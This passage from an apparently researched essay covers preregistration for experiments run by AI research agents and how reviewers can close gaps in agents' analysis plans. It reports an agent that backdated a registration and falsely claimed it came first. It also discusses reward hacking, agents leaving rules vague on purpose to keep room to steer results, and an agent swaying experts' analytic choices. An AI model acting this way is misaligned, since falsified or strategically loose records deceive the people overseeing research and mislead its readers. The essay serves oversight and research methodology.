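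However, real agents do not always pursue attractive findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use to produce a paper worthy of a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

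Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with marketable claims but gave them up in favour of negative results. This surprised the team. Seven of the 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. When the researchers repeated one task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent registered its hypotheses and also reported a negative finding.

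This counts against the idea that any agent under pressure to publish will bend its results. But the definition of reward hacking leaves out most of what a loose plan allows. It would not cover an agent that picked a convenient exclusion rule and reported it accurately, because that agent would not have hidden or misrepresented anything. One of the original authors thought the results he graded were clearly due to "post hoc choices". Some of the collaborators argued that settling early for a negative result was similar to reward hacking.

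Seeking approval can also change what agents write. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the basic soundness of these papers, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Similarly, in the audit project that an agent ran under Dong's direction, an AI reviewer refused five reports on one day, and the agent needed 31 more rounds to get them approved. In most of the later refusals, the reviewer objected to a fix the agent had written to address its objections in the previous round.

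Those reviewers were reading reports, but plans can go through the same process. In *FARS* (2026), a fully automated research system, a review agent compares the experimental plan with the original proposal, and revisions continue until the agent approves. This kind of process favours whatever wording the reviewer accepts, and the reviewer may accept a sensible-sounding hedge as readily as a rule.

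### Knowing which choices will matter

Leaving a choice open in the plan helps an agent more if it already knows which choices to leave open. An agent that works with existing data can often find this out by opening the files before it writes the plan. Thomas and colleagues stress that preregistration protects readers only if the data do not yet exist when the researchers commit to a plan. Research on language models rarely meets this condition, because anyone can query a released model at any time. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* estimates that trying another version of such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies.

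Trial runs are often necessary. For example, it is hard to write a good rule for garbled answers without having seen any. The danger depends on how the agent uses the trial data afterwards. Suppose a training method has no effect, and the agent tries it on ten independent benchmarks. It picks the benchmark with the strongest result, in either direction, and writes a binding plan to test only that benchmark.

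| Data used in the final test | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| New data only | 5% |
| The trial data and an equal amount of new data | About 21% |
| The trial data only | 40% |

In all three cases, the agent follows a plan that permits only one analysis, but the first is the only case where it chose the benchmark without seeing any of the data used in the final test.

The agent can also use trial runs to decide which parts of its plan to leave vague. If the result hardly depends on the benchmark but changes with the definition of an anomalous run, the agent can commit to one benchmark and keep the definition vague. The plan then looks strict, but the agent has given up almost none of its freedom to influence the result. New data do not solve this problem, because the agent will choose the definition after seeing them.

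The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* requires researchers to disclose their pilot history: how many prompts they tried, which models they tested during development and whether early results influenced the hypotheses. A researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but may have chosen that prompt because it gave the expected pattern.

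The agent in Dong's project went further. It registered an analysis of a third rater's labels of coding errors a day after computing the result, and claimed it had registered the analysis first. An amendment had fixed the method in advance, but three parts of the analysis were new, and Dong now counts all of it as unregistered.

That registration was a false record, which is a different problem from a vague one. More precise wording would not have helped, because even an exact plan is worthless if its author already knows the result. But the project's repository also held the result, so a reader could compare it with the registration and see that the result came before the plan.

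However, agents don't always learn well from trial runs. Those in Kirgis's study rejected reasonable hypotheses after tests too small to settle them. An agent that misreads noise like this may leave the wrong choice open in its plan and gain little from it. In other fields, trial runs are too slow or expensive for an agent to learn much from them. For example, an agent could not have run the Chicago police experiment quickly in advance to see whether four months or twelve would give the better p-value. The third premise is most convincing for existing datasets and experiments on language models, and much less so where each observation takes months to collect.

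### Protective gaps and oversights

Suppose the honesty plan defines every score but has no rule for refusals. A reviewer can't tell from the plan whether the agent forgot about refusals or left the rule out after noticing in trial runs that the result depends on them.

The better agents normally are at planning, the more suspicious the omission is, because innocent agents would make it less often. A reviewer might think there is a 10% chance that an agent is protecting itself, and that such an agent would always leave the treatment of outliers open. About three-quarters of the structured human plans in Bakker's study left that choice open. If innocent agents do so just as often, finding the gap should raise the reviewer's estimate from 10% to only about 13%. If they do so only 5% of the time, it should raise the estimate to 69%.

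However, the reviewer may not need to know the motive, because the remedy for a missing rule is to add one, no matter who left it out or why. AI tools can already find some of these gaps cheaply. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration and to identify outcome changes on ClinicalTrials.gov* used language models to check whether trial registrations fully defined their outcomes. The method caught 91% of the incompletely defined outcomes, and 98% of the outcomes it flagged were incomplete. It cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial, depending on the model.

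This answer works well for known kinds of gaps. Registries have asked for outcome definitions for years, so researchers know what a complete one contains. An agent that wanted to keep a choice open would do better to leave a gap that no checklist covers, such as how many times to retry a refused question. Motive also affects what the reviewer should do next. An agent that forgot one rule may have forgotten others, but an agent that left one out to protect itself has probably left its other gaps where the reviewer is least likely to look.

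### When agents plan better than people

An agent can write a more exhaustive plan than most people would, and can include the code for the whole analysis. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* describes case studies in which language models helped produce acceptable statistical analysis plans within 15 minutes. The review also reports that the accuracy of statistical code from language models ranged from 32% to 93%, depending on the task and how specific the prompt was. Those models were much weaker than today's, so errors in code are probably a smaller obstacle now.

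Dong's project also contains some of the best evidence that an agent can write rules that lead it to reject its own hypotheses. For nearly every study, the agent registered the hypotheses, the main outcome, the stopping rule and the conditions under which it would reject a hypothesis. It then rejected five hypotheses under those conditions.

The study measured how many faulty programs an AI auditor caught as it read them repeatedly. The agent had registered that it would describe the detection curve as levelling off only if the last reading added less than one percentage point. A fitted curve suggested a ceiling of 31.5%, but the eighth and last reading added 1.93 points, so the paper reports diminishing returns and treats the ceiling as an extrapolation. A vaguer rule, such as "if the curve appears to flatten", would have let the agent announce a ceiling.

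*LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design, used a tighter arrangement in which people kept control of the plan. Researchers wrote or approved a specification for each of its 12 studies before agents did the work. The specification listed the models to compare and every difference between them. It gave a reason for each shared setting and a rule for each setting that could vary, and it set a computing budget and the criteria for an answer. Eleven of the studies also had registered predictions. The system created a record of each run before the run started and counted failed runs towards the budget, so an agent could not easily have discarded a disappointing run unnoticed.

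A much larger experiment gave agents more freedom. Between August and November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories each produced a study on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers. Times Higher Education reports that people set the broad themes, while the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. The agents often publicly retracted mistaken claims before publication, and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones.

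According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges did a blind comparison of 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people. The agents' papers averaged 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for the human papers, and 9.32 against 7.23 for how well the claims matched the evidence.

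These scores need some caution because a paper can look rigorous without being so, just as a plan can look complete when it isn't. Times Higher Education quotes the researchers as saying that agents frequently overstated null findings and missed errors in code when evaluation relied on the text alone. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026), a Vietnamese account, reports that running the code to check important review comments reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. The judges also scored finished papers, which can describe an analysis exactly even if the agent chose it after seeing the results.

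People don't set a high standard for comparison either. Alizadeh and colleagues took their human benchmark from a project in which 73 teams analysed the same immigration data. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions. Many teams must have drawn conclusions from their tests without a rule that other teams shared.

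An agent that plans as well as the average researcher would therefore be no worse than current practice, at least for a single study. The risk grows with the number of studies, because a popular agent that tends to overlook missing data could repeat that omission in thousands of plans at once, while a researcher with the same habit affects only their own work.

### Three origins of a loose plan

An agent might write a loose plan because it imitates people. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and most published preregistrations are loose, so a model may leave the usual gaps in its own plan even if it gains nothing from them.

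The agent might also write vague plans out of a habit shaped by reward. If loose plans lead to approval and attractive findings more often, training will strengthen the wording they share. The agent doesn't have to represent the reason, just as a laboratory can keep its most successful prompt without knowing why it works.

The last possibility is that the agent leaves a rule out on purpose because it recognises that the rule could block the result it wants. Only this would be scheming, which means pursuing a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. Imitation and habit can produce an equally loose plan without any hidden goal.

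| Origin | Where the gaps should fall | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Where human plans have them, such as outliers and missing data | A direct question about each missing rule, or better examples |
| Habit shaped by reward | Where vagueness paid off in training, even in studies where it no longer helps | Different rewards in training |
| Deliberate intent | At the choices that decide the result of this particular study | Whether the agent expects to benefit, or expects the reviewer to notice |

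Researchers could test these predictions by restarting an agent with the same instructions but different trial results. The first results could depend on the definition of an anomalous run, and the second on how the agent scores refusals. An agent that merely imitates human plans should leave the same choice vague both times. If it instead leaves vague whichever choice affects the results, imitation cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers could then tell the agent that somebody else will run the study and get the credit. This could help separate habit from intent, because an agent protecting its own result would have less reason to be vague. However, a capable agent might recognise the test and write a stricter plan than usual.

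Existing studies offer only hints. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* scored analysis plans written by AI systems on six aspects of sound method, using an AI scorer checked against the ratings of ten data scientists. A baseline system averaged 53.7% overall but only 5.3% on whether enough usable data were available. Human plans are weakest in a similar area. A specialised data-analysis agent scored 66.5% on that aspect. The task did not reward either system for leaving gaps, so the baseline's low score looks like an oversight. The paper attributes it to a known weakness of language models in noticing missing or faulty data. This explanation does not require the system to be imitating human plans or to have a motive for leaving gaps.

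Agents can also lose track of rules. Kirgis and colleagues set rules for how long the agents should explore before settling on an approach. The agents acknowledged these rules early on but later ignored them, and one that had planned about 42 hours of exploration stopped after five. Both of the agents' papers also exceeded the page limit, which gained the agents nothing and would have led a conference to reject the papers unread. The researchers blame the way agents condense their earlier work during long projects, which can drop instructions. An agent could forget its own research plan in the same way and deviate from it without any motive.

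Alizadeh's experiment provides a rough test of whether agents write looser plans when looseness would help them. One prompt told Claude Code to find support for the hypothesis, and a rule for what counted as support could only make that harder. Claude Code left the rule out of 12 of 20 designs under this prompt, compared with 9 of 20 under the neutral prompt. If the prompt made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about half the time. However, 20 designs per prompt are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

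## Finding and closing the gaps before approval

The reviewer can refuse to approve the honesty plan until the agent has closed the gaps in it, whatever caused them. Finding the gaps is harder. Forms, attached code and language models can all help, but almost all the evidence on these methods comes from plans that people wrote.

### Forms and the five points of Pre-SPEC

A structured form covers choices that an author might otherwise skip, although most human plans written on one still lacked a usable rule for missing data. An agent can fill in every box in seconds, so a reviewer learns little from a completed form. The form is more useful if each box requires a rule that a program could apply. For example, "State the condition for removing a run, or write 'none'" is harder to answer vaguely than "How will you handle outliers?", which allows the answer "We will examine them carefully."

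Kahan and colleagues propose a shorter checklist, called Pre-SPEC, for the main analysis of a clinical trial:

1. Specify the analysis before recruitment begins.
2. Specify a single primary analysis strategy.
3. Plan each aspect of it, including at least which participants to analyse, the statistical model, the covariates and the handling of missing data.
4. Give enough detail for a third party to carry out the analysis independently, ideally by including the code.
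5. Where a choice depends on the data, use a deterministic rule.

The checklist targets faults that are common in trials. Kahan and colleagues collected figures from two reviews, one of 70 Danish trials approved in 1994–95 and one of 100 protocols for trials indexed in November 2016. The table shows the share of protocols with each fault. A dash means Kahan and colleagues give no figure.

| Aspect of the analysis | Missing from the protocol | Too little detail | Left to judgment after seeing the data | Several versions, none marked as primary |
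|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants to analyse | 27–47% | 64% | – | 11% |
| Statistical model | 11–20% | 42% | 19% | 11% |
| Covariates | 27% | 23% | 8% | 9% |
| Missing data | 66–77% | 17% | – | 2% |

Kahan and colleagues based the five points on existing guidelines for trials and illustrated them by rewriting one protocol. The points are therefore a sensible checklist, but this doesn't show that researchers who use them p-hack less. Pre-SPEC also assumes that the trial already has one primary outcome, so a reviewer of the honesty plan would first have to get the agent to reduce its ten benchmarks to one. For an agent, "before recruitment" should mean before it has scored any model whose results will count.

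### Ruling out other analyses

The easiest repair is to add a closing statement such as "This is our only confirmatory analysis, and we will label everything else as exploratory." This stops the author from adding a second hypothesis or outcome later.

The statement doesn't fix vague wording. "We will exclude anomalous runs" is already part of the honesty plan, so the agent could apply any of that sentence's four readings and call the result the planned analysis. But the statement does let the reviewer ask which analysis is confirmatory. If the plan contains only one, the agent should be able to point to it.

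### Attaching the code

An agent can write the whole analysis as a program before the study starts, which forces it to settle many choices that a written plan can leave vague. The program needs to start from the raw data, because if it starts from a "clean" file, the agent can still decide what to exclude while cleaning the data.

Code can leave choices unstated too. The protocol that Kahan and colleagues rewrote ends with commands for Stata, a statistics program. The commands don't mention excluding patients with no recorded outcomes because Stata drops those patients automatically. The prose mentions this exclusion, but a plan consisting only of code would not. There is also a small mismatch between the commands, which identify patients by "patient_id", and the explanation, which uses "participant_id". A trial run on made-up data would catch this kind of error. The plan should also name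 the software version and specify whether the text or the code prevails if they conflict.

Agents seem able to follow a rule in code, at least in easy conditions. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes an agent for bioequivalence studies, which test whether two versions of a drug behave alike in the body. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the agent on 14 simulated cases, each in a separate session, and reached the same decision as the coded rule every time. However, an agent that strayed from its rule 10% of the time would still match it in all 14 cases in 23% of such tests. The sessions also received only a start command and the case, so nothing pushed the agent towards a particular decision.

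The same agent gets new decision rules only after its developer proposes them and a separate validator runs them. Similarly, in the honesty study, someone other than the agent could keep the approved program and run it on the final data.

### Reading silence against the author

A reviewer can also remove the reward for vagueness. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, a rule known as *contra proferentem*. For a research plan, the equivalent would be that an author who leaves a choice open can claim a finding only if it holds however the choice is made. If *A*(*D*) is the set of permitted analyses and *p_q*(*D*) is the p-value from analysis *q*, the result counts as significant only if

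max *p_q*(*D*) ≤ 0.05, taken over every *q* in *A*(*D*).

This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5%, provided that the plan permits at least one valid analysis whatever the data look like. The largest p-value can be 0.05 or less only if that analysis's p-value is too, which happens at most 5% of the time when there is no effect.

In the earlier example with four readings of "anomalous", the agent would have to report the largest p-value, 0.86. In the rough estimate for the honesty plan, a useless method had a 65% chance of producing something to report. This rule lowers that chance to at most 5%, so the agent gains nothing from a vague plan.

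The rule makes real effects harder to detect. If a plan permits two independent analyses, each with an 80% chance of detecting an effect, both will detect it only 64% of the time. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the loss is normally smaller. The plan's author can avoid it by writing a proper rule.

Somebody other than the author has to list the permitted analyses, because the author could leave out the inconvenient ones. The silence rule should require whichever reading is worst for the author's preferred conclusion, which is not always the one with the largest p-value. For example, a company that wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability hopes for a non-significant result.

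A simpler version assumes that any step the plan doesn't mention won't be taken, so there are no exclusions, covariates or transformations unless the plan lists them. This works much like a laboratory's default procedures, but some choices have no "do nothing" option. For example, when a model refuses to answer, the analysis has to either score the refusal or exclude it, and excluding it is also a choice.

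No study seems to have tested either version on preregistrations. The limit on false positives follows from the arithmetic, but nobody knows whether authors would respond by writing clearer plans.

### Giving the plan to fresh agents

With research agents, a reviewer can run Olken's two-programmer test for real:

1. Make several fake datasets with the same structure as the real one. Include awkward cases, such as a crashed run, a refusal, a blank answer and a score exactly on a cut-off.
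2. Give the plan and the fake data to several agents that have not seen the author's notes, conversations or trial results. Each one writes and runs the analysis by itself.
3. Compare which observations they kept, how they scored them, which test they ran and what verdict they reached.
4. For each disagreement, ask which sentence of the plan each agent followed. If one agent contradicted the plan, it made a mistake. If neither did, the plan left a choice open.
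5. Have the author add a rule, then repeat the test with new agents and new data.

New data in each round prevent the author from fixing only the cases that have already come up.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this procedure on preregistrations. The evidence that it would find gaps is indirect but fairly strong. Nine human teams reconstructed very different patient groups from one published description, and thousands of AI analysts reached conflicting conclusions even though their instructions fixed the quantity to estimate. Neither study measured how many of a plan's gaps such disagreements would reveal, or how often they would be false alarms.

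A handful of agents can easily miss a gap. If 20% of agents would choose the less common reading of a sentence, five agents will all choose the same reading about 33% of the time, and ten will do so about 11% of the time. Running more agents takes little compute compared with training ten models, although somebody still has to sort through their disagreements.

### When the agents share habits

The calculation is much less favourable if nearly all the agents fill a gap the same way. In a recent experiment, a data-analysis agent had to make five decisions, each with two defensible options. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when nobody told it which to prefer. Five fresh copies would therefore agree on all five decisions at least 62% of the time (0.91^5), and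 a reviewer might conclude there was nothing to decide.

In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had AI models repeat a study that 164 human teams had already done, and found that the models concentrated on a narrow set of choices. But Alizadeh and colleagues found that separate runs of Claude Code and Codex varied in method at least as much as human teams did. The amount of agreement evidently depends on the task, so a reviewer can't assume that a lack of disagreement among five agents means the same thing for every plan.

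Using agents from several companies should help find gaps. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to look for support for a hypothesis, the two agents changed different modelling decisions. Across 193 decisions, the correlation between their changes was −0.06, practically zero. A gap that one agent overlooks may therefore be obvious in the other's work.

The reviewer can also give the agents opposing goals. One group tries to produce the largest improvement in honesty that the plan's wording allows, and the other tries to produce the smallest. If both groups follow the plan and get different results from the same fake data, the plan still leaves a choice open, even if every agent would have made the same choice without these goals. The instruction has to state the goal directly, because giving the agents a point of view may not be enough. In the immigration study by Gunsilius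 and colleagues, 13 of 20 runs with a pro-immigration prompt led with the original analysis, as did 11 of 20 with an anti-immigration prompt. Explicit instructions to search for support had much larger effects in the study of thousands of AI analysts.

Opposing goals still won't reveal a reading that occurs to none of the agents. An author built on the same model would probably miss that reading too when it came to analyse the data, but a person directing the study might not. (Replaying an agent on resampled data, as Gunsilius and colleagues do, can correct for some selection afterwards, but only once the data exist.)

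### Automated checkers

A cheaper method is to have a language model read the plan and list its gaps. A reviewer could use a prompt like this invented one:

> List every point where two competent analysts could both follow this plan and do different things. For each point, quote the sentence responsible or name the missing rule. Describe both actions, and give a small dataset for which they would lead to different verdicts.

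The dataset is the most useful part of the answer because the reviewer can run both analyses on it and see whether the verdict changes. This check matters because a model asked for gaps will probably list some whether or not they are important.

The wording of the prompt can greatly affect the answer. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which adding or removing a colon in the required output format changed language models' accuracy on a classification task by up to 76 percentage points. A laboratory that checks many plans should therefore use the same prompt and model for all of them, and test both on plans with known gaps.

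RegCheck is a free tool for comparing a registration with the finished paper. The user chooses what to check, such as the sample size or the exclusion criteria. The software finds relevant passages in both documents, and a language model then labels each item as a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to judge. RegCheck normally handles each item in a separate request, so that a mistake about the hypotheses does not influence the answer about the analysis. Each verdict comes with quotations that the user can check.

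RegCheck doesn't solve the reviewer's problem, because there is no paper to compare with the plan when it awaits approval. Its accuracy also hasn't been measured yet. Cummins and colleagues report good impressions from their own testing, in which the tool found deviations that members of the team had missed, but they say this cannot replace a formal evaluation. They plan to compare RegCheck's answers with those of human coders and to test it on artificial documents with planted inconsistencies. A perfect benchmark is hard to build because experts often disagree about what counts as a deviation.

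Some parts of RegCheck could still be useful before approval. A reviewer could treat a judgment of "too little evidence" as a warning that the plan has no rule. The version that runs locally can also repeat each judgment several times and report the most common answer. The less common answers would be at least as useful for finding gaps, because they may come from another reasonable reading of the plan.

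The tool for clinical trial registrations described earlier caught 91% of incompletely defined outcomes, but its accuracy has been measured only for that kind of gap, and not on plans written to get past the checker.

### What human approval adds

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that an expert asked to approve a plan may simply accept the agent's choices. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a paper from Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 people experienced in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory programme for farms with the help of Claude Code. The farms and their data were fictional. Participants had to make four decisions about the analysis and recommend whether to extend or end the programme.

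*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the two defensible options for each decision. For each participant and decision, the researchers secretly flipped a coin to choose which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The percentages for each decision come from Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report.

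| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels, or changes over time (difference-in-differences) | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only farms in the programme | 81% |

On average, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

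The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The registered analysis estimated it at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the p-value was 0.037 without adjustment for participants' characteristics, and that both tests were one-sided. If the plan had left the adjustment open, the researchers could have reported a significant effect. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

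KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. The criticism is fair, but flexible analysis could hardly have produced the main result, a difference of 72 percentage points between people whose agents favoured opposite options. The more serious limits are on how widely the result applies. The researchers told the agent to take sides, which probably made it more persuasive than usual. They used one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts.

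The experiment also didn't ask anyone to approve a research plan. A reviewer who isn't working with the agent may be more sceptical, but may also see fewer of the alternatives, because a finished plan usually presents just one option. Following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable. A reviewer can accept a reasonable choice without raising the false-positive rate if the agent fixes it before seeing any relevant data. The greater danger is that the reviewer doesn't notice there was a choice. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

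The researchers' suggestions include having agents argue for both options and asking for the expert's opinion first, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news agency. A reviewer could write down an outcome and an exclusion rule before opening the agent's plan, then look for differences. This might help, but it is weak protection, because participants who had already taken a side still switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed with them.

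Removing the agent would have its own risks. Another 11 analysts chose to work without AI, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Those working without AI also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. The 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the agent prevented errors, but it gives no reason to think that people would do better alone.

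### Plans that nobody reads

Every repair so far can make a plan longer. An agent can easily write fifty pages of rules, but the reviewer's time is limited, and a gap on page 37 may be harder to find than one in a short paragraph. People already neglect much shorter documents. Cummins and colleagues cite a survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3% had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years.

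The reviewer can limit the rules to one page and move background and justifications elsewhere. Details such as training settings can go in the code. To check that the page is complete, fresh agents can write the analysis from the page and its data files without seeing the author's program. If their results on the fake data differ from the program's, either the page has a gap or the program does something that isn't on the page.

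A reviewer who punishes every deviation from a specific plan will teach authors to write vague plans again. The full procedure makes most sense when somebody will act on the result, and it is excessive for exploratory work, where a laboratory only wants ideas to test later.

### The honesty plan, rewritten

The original plan had two sentences and permitted at least 240 analyses. This version fits on a page and assumes that the agent has attached its code, starting model, benchmarks, prompts and scoring program:

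> 1. We do not know whether the new method raises or lowers honesty.
> 2. We will train ten models from the attached starting model, using the settings and ten random seeds in the attached code. The code has assigned five seeds at random to the new method and five to the standard method.
> 3. We will restart a crashed run once from its last saved copy. If it crashes again, we will use the starting model in its place.
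> 4. Each model will answer every question in the ten attached benchmarks once, with the attached prompts and settings. An answer scores 1 if the attached program marks it as honest and 0 otherwise. Refusals, blank answers and unreadable answers score 0.
> 5. A model's honesty score is the average of its ten benchmark percentages. We will keep every model and every answer, and will not look at any scores until all ten models have finished.
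> 6. The effect is the average score with the new method minus the average with the standard method. There are 252 ways to divide the ten scores between the methods, five each. The p-value is the share of these that give an effect at least as large in either direction.
> 7. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, we will conclude that the new method raises honesty if the effect is positive and lowers it if the effect is negative. The study is inconclusive if the p-value is above 0.05 or if we do not have all ten scores by 30 June.
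> 8. This is our only confirmatory analysis. Everything else, including any comparison of easy and hard tasks, is exploratory. If the text and code conflict, we will follow the code. If neither settles a choice, we will claim a rise or a fall only if every reasonable option leads to that conclusion.

The ten benchmarks now produce one score, all tasks count, the agent cannot drop a run as "anomalous", and a missing answer always scores 0. These changes reduce the 240 possible analyses to one. The plan also fixes the statistical test, which the count of 240 did not include. Without the attachments, the agent could still choose the benchmarks or the prompts.

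A reviewer might still ask for a different rule on refusals, because a refusal can be an honest response. The last rule also depends on what counts as a "reasonable" option, though a dispute about that can only lose the agent a finding.

Suppose the ten models end up with the same scores as in the earlier example. Under the original plan, the agent could drop one or two runs and report a significant gain of 2.5 or 3 points. Under the new plan, it has to report a gain of 0.4 points with a p-value of 0.96 and call the result inconclusive. It can still report, as an exploratory finding to test on new models, that one run did unusually badly and the gain looks larger without it.
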